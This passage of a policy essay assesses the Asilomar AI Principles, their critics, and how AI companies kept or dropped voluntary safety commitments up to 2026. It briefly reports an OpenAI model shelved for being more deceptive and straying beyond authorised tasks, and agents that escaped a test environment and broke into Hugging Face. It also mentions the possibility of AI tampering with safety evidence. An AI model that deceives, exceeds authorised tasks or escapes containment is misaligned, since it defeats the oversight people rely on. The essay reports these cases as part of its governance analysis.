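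Blue and Hogan are largely right that the public was excluded. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls its conferences "invite-only", and Blue and Hogan list prominent critics of the industry who did not attend this one, such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender. FLI did open a web page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment if they stayed civil, but the text was already final and no comment seems to have changed it. Blue and Hogan go too far when they write that nobody at the conference represented the perspectives of disadvantaged groups. Patrick Lin told Conn that one of his favourite speakers was Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union.

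Industry's interest in the outcome is easy to show, but the effect of that interest is much harder to establish. Rehbein's example of the conflict was Elon Musk, one of the sponsors, who had called AI the most serious threat to human survival while his company Tesla made money from it. People in that position seldom ask whether anyone should build the technology at all, and the preamble doesn't include that question.

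Some of the principles do go against commercial interests. Under Principle 15, for instance, the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly". But a company could support this without giving anything up, because the principle doesn't specify how broadly. Hibbard pointed out that Principles 14 and 15 could mean subsistence welfare for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of large AI systems.

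The charge of longtermism is the weakest of the three. Only five of the 23 principles are in the long-term group, and several others deal with problems people already had in 2017. Principle 8 is about AI in court decisions, and American courts were already using software to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Bartosch and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation that found a risk of racial discrimination in this software. Principles 12 and 13 cover privacy, and Principle 15 covers the distribution of wealth. Blue and Hogan also connect Principle 14, on benefiting "as many people as possible", with longtermism, but the principle doesn't mention future generations. Lin made the better objection that adding up benefits in this way could justify severely harming a small group if everyone else gained enough.

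Blue and Hogan have a stronger case about what the text leaves out. None of the principles mentions discrimination, AI's environmental damage or the conditions of the people whose labour AI depends on. Bartosch and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint, that the long-term principles were far too permissive. They wanted states to agree on red lines before anyone could build highly capable AI. Both criticisms can be partly right, because a text can give distant dangers a lot of attention and still require very little to be done about them.

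### Publicity, control and buying time

Hibbard refused to sign because Principles 7 and 8 call for explanations only when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a court decision. He wanted developers to tell the public the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, arguing that many of the effects would be too subtle for people to notice. He worried most about talking companions that could manipulate their users' political opinions. He cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that respectable companies hide misconduct in secret software.

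This publication requirement would be easier to enforce than most of the 23 principles, since an inspector could check whether a company had published the required information. Somebody would still have to define "advanced" and decide how much detail "means" requires. The main objection is that publication helps criminals build harmful AI. Hibbard replied that criminals would mostly lack data rather than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects from their use of electricity and computing power. Bartosch and colleagues wanted developers to deposit source code and training data with state institutions, where the public could see them, but admitted that disclosing algorithms increases the risk of misuse.

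Richard Stevens, a lawyer at the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, feared too much control rather than too little. In *Asilomar AI Principles: Ethics to Guide a Top-Down Control Regime*, Stevens (2021) repeatedly asked who decides what the principles' words mean. Principle 10 requires AI to match "human values", and he expected designers to choose those values. Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" with policy-makers, and he thought experts could use this to dismiss critics as unconstructive. He noted that the Soviet constitution had also guaranteed extensive rights.

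Stevens and the German critics found many of the same gaps. Both observed that "undirected" and "beneficial" in Principle 1 aren't opposites, and both asked who decides what is beneficial. But Bartosch and colleagues wanted democratic states to settle such questions by law, while Stevens distrusted government experts and wanted precise limits on power, like those in the US Bill of Rights. His fear of a control regime would apply to a law that copied the principles' wording and added penalties, because officials could then decide after the fact what "satisfactory" or "unreasonably" meant. It doesn't apply to the principles themselves, which have no enforcement.

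In *Critique of the Asilomar AI Principles* (2022), Olivér Gábor argued that technology is moving towards greater autonomy, that restrictions on AI can at most delay this, and that humans will eventually have to adapt through their own evolution. His argument relies on a contestable claim that evolution tends towards ever more complex organisation, and it makes the principles sound more restrictive than they are. A delay could also be very useful if researchers used it to learn how to control the systems, which is roughly the kind of research that should be funded under Principle 2.

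### The reply that the principles were only goals

In its February 2017 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". The organisers never claimed to be writing law. By that standard, it is a mistake to fault the principles for lacking inspectors and fines, and the critics discussed here are evidence that the discussion took place.

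Defending the principles as only goals means conceding that a signature is no assurance that a company is safe, and that a government can't treat the list as a substitute for regulation. It also doesn't excuse the vague wording. Sweden's goal of having no road deaths is aspirational too, but anyone can count the deaths to measure progress, and there is no similar way to measure progress towards a goal that depends on words like "strict" or "unreasonably".

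Lin, who had signed the principles, thought norms were "much better than nothing" but expected trouble if they became the main line of defence. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published in February 2026, its president, Max Tegmark, argued that people's safety and rights shouldn't depend on a company's internal decisions and urged lawmakers to write red lines for AI into law.

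## What signatories and their companies did as competition grew

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the principles in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI quoted Principle 20, which says people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said this wasn't happening. It wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if they didn't agree quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles.

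No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so this was hardly compliance. Elon Musk, who signed both the principles and the letter, had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out. xAI released its first chatbot in November 2023. The model was weaker than GPT-4, so the company arguably stayed within the limit FLI had proposed, but it still added to the competition Musk wanted to pause.

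In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered doubts about whether a pause was realistic by pointing to the biologists of the 1970s. But the biologists stopped work before their main conference, to give experts time to assess the hazards. As Blue and Hogan point out, FLI asked for its moratorium years after publishing its principles. By then the companies had products to sell and faced competition.

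### Why each developer gains by cutting safety work

Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety. But each developer may do better by skimping, whatever the others do. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each test a new model fully or cut the tests short. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
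|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts tests | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by cutting its tests and 3 by completing them. If B cuts its tests, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing fully. Cutting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by testing fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

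A fine of 2 for cutting tests would reverse the result, making full testing better for A whatever its competitor did. Cutting tests would then give A 2 instead of 4 against a careful competitor and 0 instead of 2 against a careless one. A broken promise could have the same effect if losing customers or staff as a result lowered a company's payoff by more than 1. Going back on the Asilomar principles probably lowers a company's payoff by much less, since only individuals signed them.

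The dilemma is somewhat weaker for real companies because they deal with each other repeatedly, can publish test results, and can be ruined by an accident they cause. It is worst when companies can't see how carefully their competitors test and when most of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the company that caused it.

Anthropic used a related argument in February 2026 to justify dropping its commitment to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the principles in 2017 while at OpenAI. Anthropic's original safety policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole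 industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Even a company that cared only about the public, and not about its own profits, might then keep going. But any developer can make this argument, and most probably think they are more careful than their competitors. Anthropic also conceded that the situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

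Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and one company might be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security against theft by governments was "currently not possible". These are real problems with the old policy, but they also make a binding rule harder to write. The announcement doesn't mention the Asilomar principles.

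Anthropic replaced the old promise with new ones that depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their safety measures and delay its own work until it has done so. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. This is in some ways closer to Principle 5 than pausing alone, because it rewards others for being careful. However, a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise to match the rest.

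### When companies did slow down

The dilemma can't fully explain what companies did, because OpenAI has held back a finished product. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

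OpenAI's decision to hold back a deceptive agent is good evidence that a company can keep to an internal standard under competition, at least when the sacrifice is moderate. The delay was short, since OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the agent back, because a deceptive agent is a poor product. It has not publicly connected the decision to Asilomar.

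Altman also said that OpenAI had to pause its model training that summer, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The pause was closer to what FLI had asked for in 2023, although one company did it alone after an accident. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI's policy calls for a halt in development, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

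Companies have also cooperated. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results. This testing is probably the closest companies have come to following Principle 5, because each let a competitor see faults it might have missed or kept quiet about. But either company could stop at any time, and neither gave the other a say over its releases.

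In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Amodei signed it, and the programmer Simon Willison lists Ilya Sutskever, another signatory of the principles, as having signed too. Anca Dragan, who had commented on the principles for FLI as a Berkeley professor, signed as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. No company had endorsed the principles in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this statement, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

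The signers didn't promise to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them "don't want a pause" but would like the option of one later. The signers said competitive pressure kept any laboratory from slowing down alone, which implies that laboratories need outside help to follow Principle 5. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement themselves, with independent parties verifying it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

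Some critics think nobody needs to slow down. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that three years after FLI's letter, humans are still around and US unemployment is only 4.3%. That counts against anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that could design their own successors, which worried the July signers.

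### Weapons

Google published its own AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The company listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Demis Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles the year before, but the staff protest explains Google's promise much better than his signature does.

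The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a separate pledge on lethal autonomous weapons the same month. Its signers hold that people must never let a machine decide whether someone dies. FLI now counts 5,218 signatures. Hassabis also signed this pledge.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of excluded uses. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified this in a blog post by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law. Dropping the list didn't break Principle 18, which is about an arms race in autonomous weapons, because Google hadn't said it would build any. But the justification should worry anyone who relies on the principle, since fear of falling behind other countries also drives arms races.

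Anthropic kept to a weapons restriction under much more direct pressure. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Amodei mainly argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, so his objection might not last as the technology improves. That same week, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The two decisions suggest that voluntary norms sometimes hold, but not reliably.

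### AI that speeds up AI research

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently" meet the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

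Outside evidence is consistent with this but far from conclusive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

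Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

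Principle 22 covers only systems designed to improve or copy themselves, so a company could once have argued that it didn't apply to a coding assistant. That argument is now harder for Anthropic to make. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, with a warning that it will lose to competitors otherwise.

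Anthropic's policy gives a fairly good idea of what the "strict safety and control measures" in Principle 22 could be. The table compares the company's own plan for this threshold with its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse of models | Ambitious security research and better testing of safeguards | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states gain little ability to cause a catastrophe |
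| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs | Controls that even the chief executive can't get around |
| Models with dangerous goals | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including study of its internal workings | A strong argument that the models are safe, allowing for AI having tampered with the evidence |
| Poor judgement by the developer | Risk reports that at least one outside party reviews | Third parties that decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate |

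The right-hand column is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "strict". Anthropic says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced, so the measures it has promised may not be enough. A strict rule would also have to specify when the research must stop and who outside the company can stop it, because logs and reports help people notice a problem but someone still has to act on them.

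*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, summarises Anthropic's 2 November filing. The company told investors that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. Anthropic could abandon this position more easily than a rule. It also said it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

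### Who controls the companies

Under Principle 23, superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Anthropic has a similar aim in its certificate of incorporation, which defines its public benefit purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

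Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects it from investors who want it to put profit first, but doesn't give the public a vote. The people named as beneficiaries can't enforce the company's purpose either, because Delaware law allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties.

Other leading companies are no more accountable to humanity. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its commercial company, while investors and employees own most of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Musk controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. At each company, a small group would decide how to use superintelligence, though any of these groups might use it generously.

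### What studies of voluntary commitments found

In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether reading a code of ethics changes what people decide. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work, and showed some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They found no statistically significant difference between the answers of people who had seen the code and those who hadn't. Participants saw the code only briefly and made hypothetical choices, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from publicly signing a text or helping to write it. But the result makes it hard to assume that good principles improve decisions just by being available.

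In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the White House from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these may have had good security that they kept secret. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment, it will rarely face serious consequences for breaking it.

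FLI has graded companies since 2024. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts assessed eight companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, the subject of Principle 21. FLI campaigns for tighter regulation and chose both the panel and the categories, so the grades aren't neutral. But they do show that FLI, the organisation behind the principles, doesn't think the leading developers live up to one of the most important ones.

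Anthropic offers some evidence in the other direction. It says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is believable because the old policy tied specific safeguards to specific abilities, so staff could tell when they hadn't finished the work.

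### From principles to law

In 2017 Aguirre had hoped people would interpret Principle 1 in many ways, but by 2024 he had lost patience with voluntary restraint. He wrote that safety and responsibility "will have to be imposed from the outside". The institute had been moving toward this view since the pause letter. When the letter's six months ran out, FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023).

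Principle 23 had allowed superintelligence for good purposes, but the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, but it is still a petition, and a law based on it would have to specify who decides when scientists agree. Max Tegmark called for legal red lines in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The dispute helped his argument because the limits on military use then depended on one company's willingness to lose a customer.

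Several laws now cover the same ground as the principles and have penalties.

| Subject | Law | What companies must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data (Principle 12) | EU General Data Protection Regulation, applied since 2018 | Give people access to their data and, in many cases, delete it on request | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Catastrophic risk (Principle 21) | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
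| Safety of the most capable models (Principles 6 and 21) | EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 | Test the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

None of the three laws in the table cites Asilomar in its text. The EU adopted the data protection regulation in 2016, before the conference. The AI Act's drafters cited 2019 ethics guidelines by a European Commission expert group, and California's lawmakers cited a working group convened by Governor Newsom. There is better evidence that company safety policies influenced the rules on advanced models. Anthropic says the ideas in these policies helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research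 centre, also calls the policies a foundation for such laws. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but SB 53 does require a published framework much like these policies.

That origin also limits what SB 53 can do. A developer must follow its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its duties under the law, so a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy may not be enforceable under SB 53.
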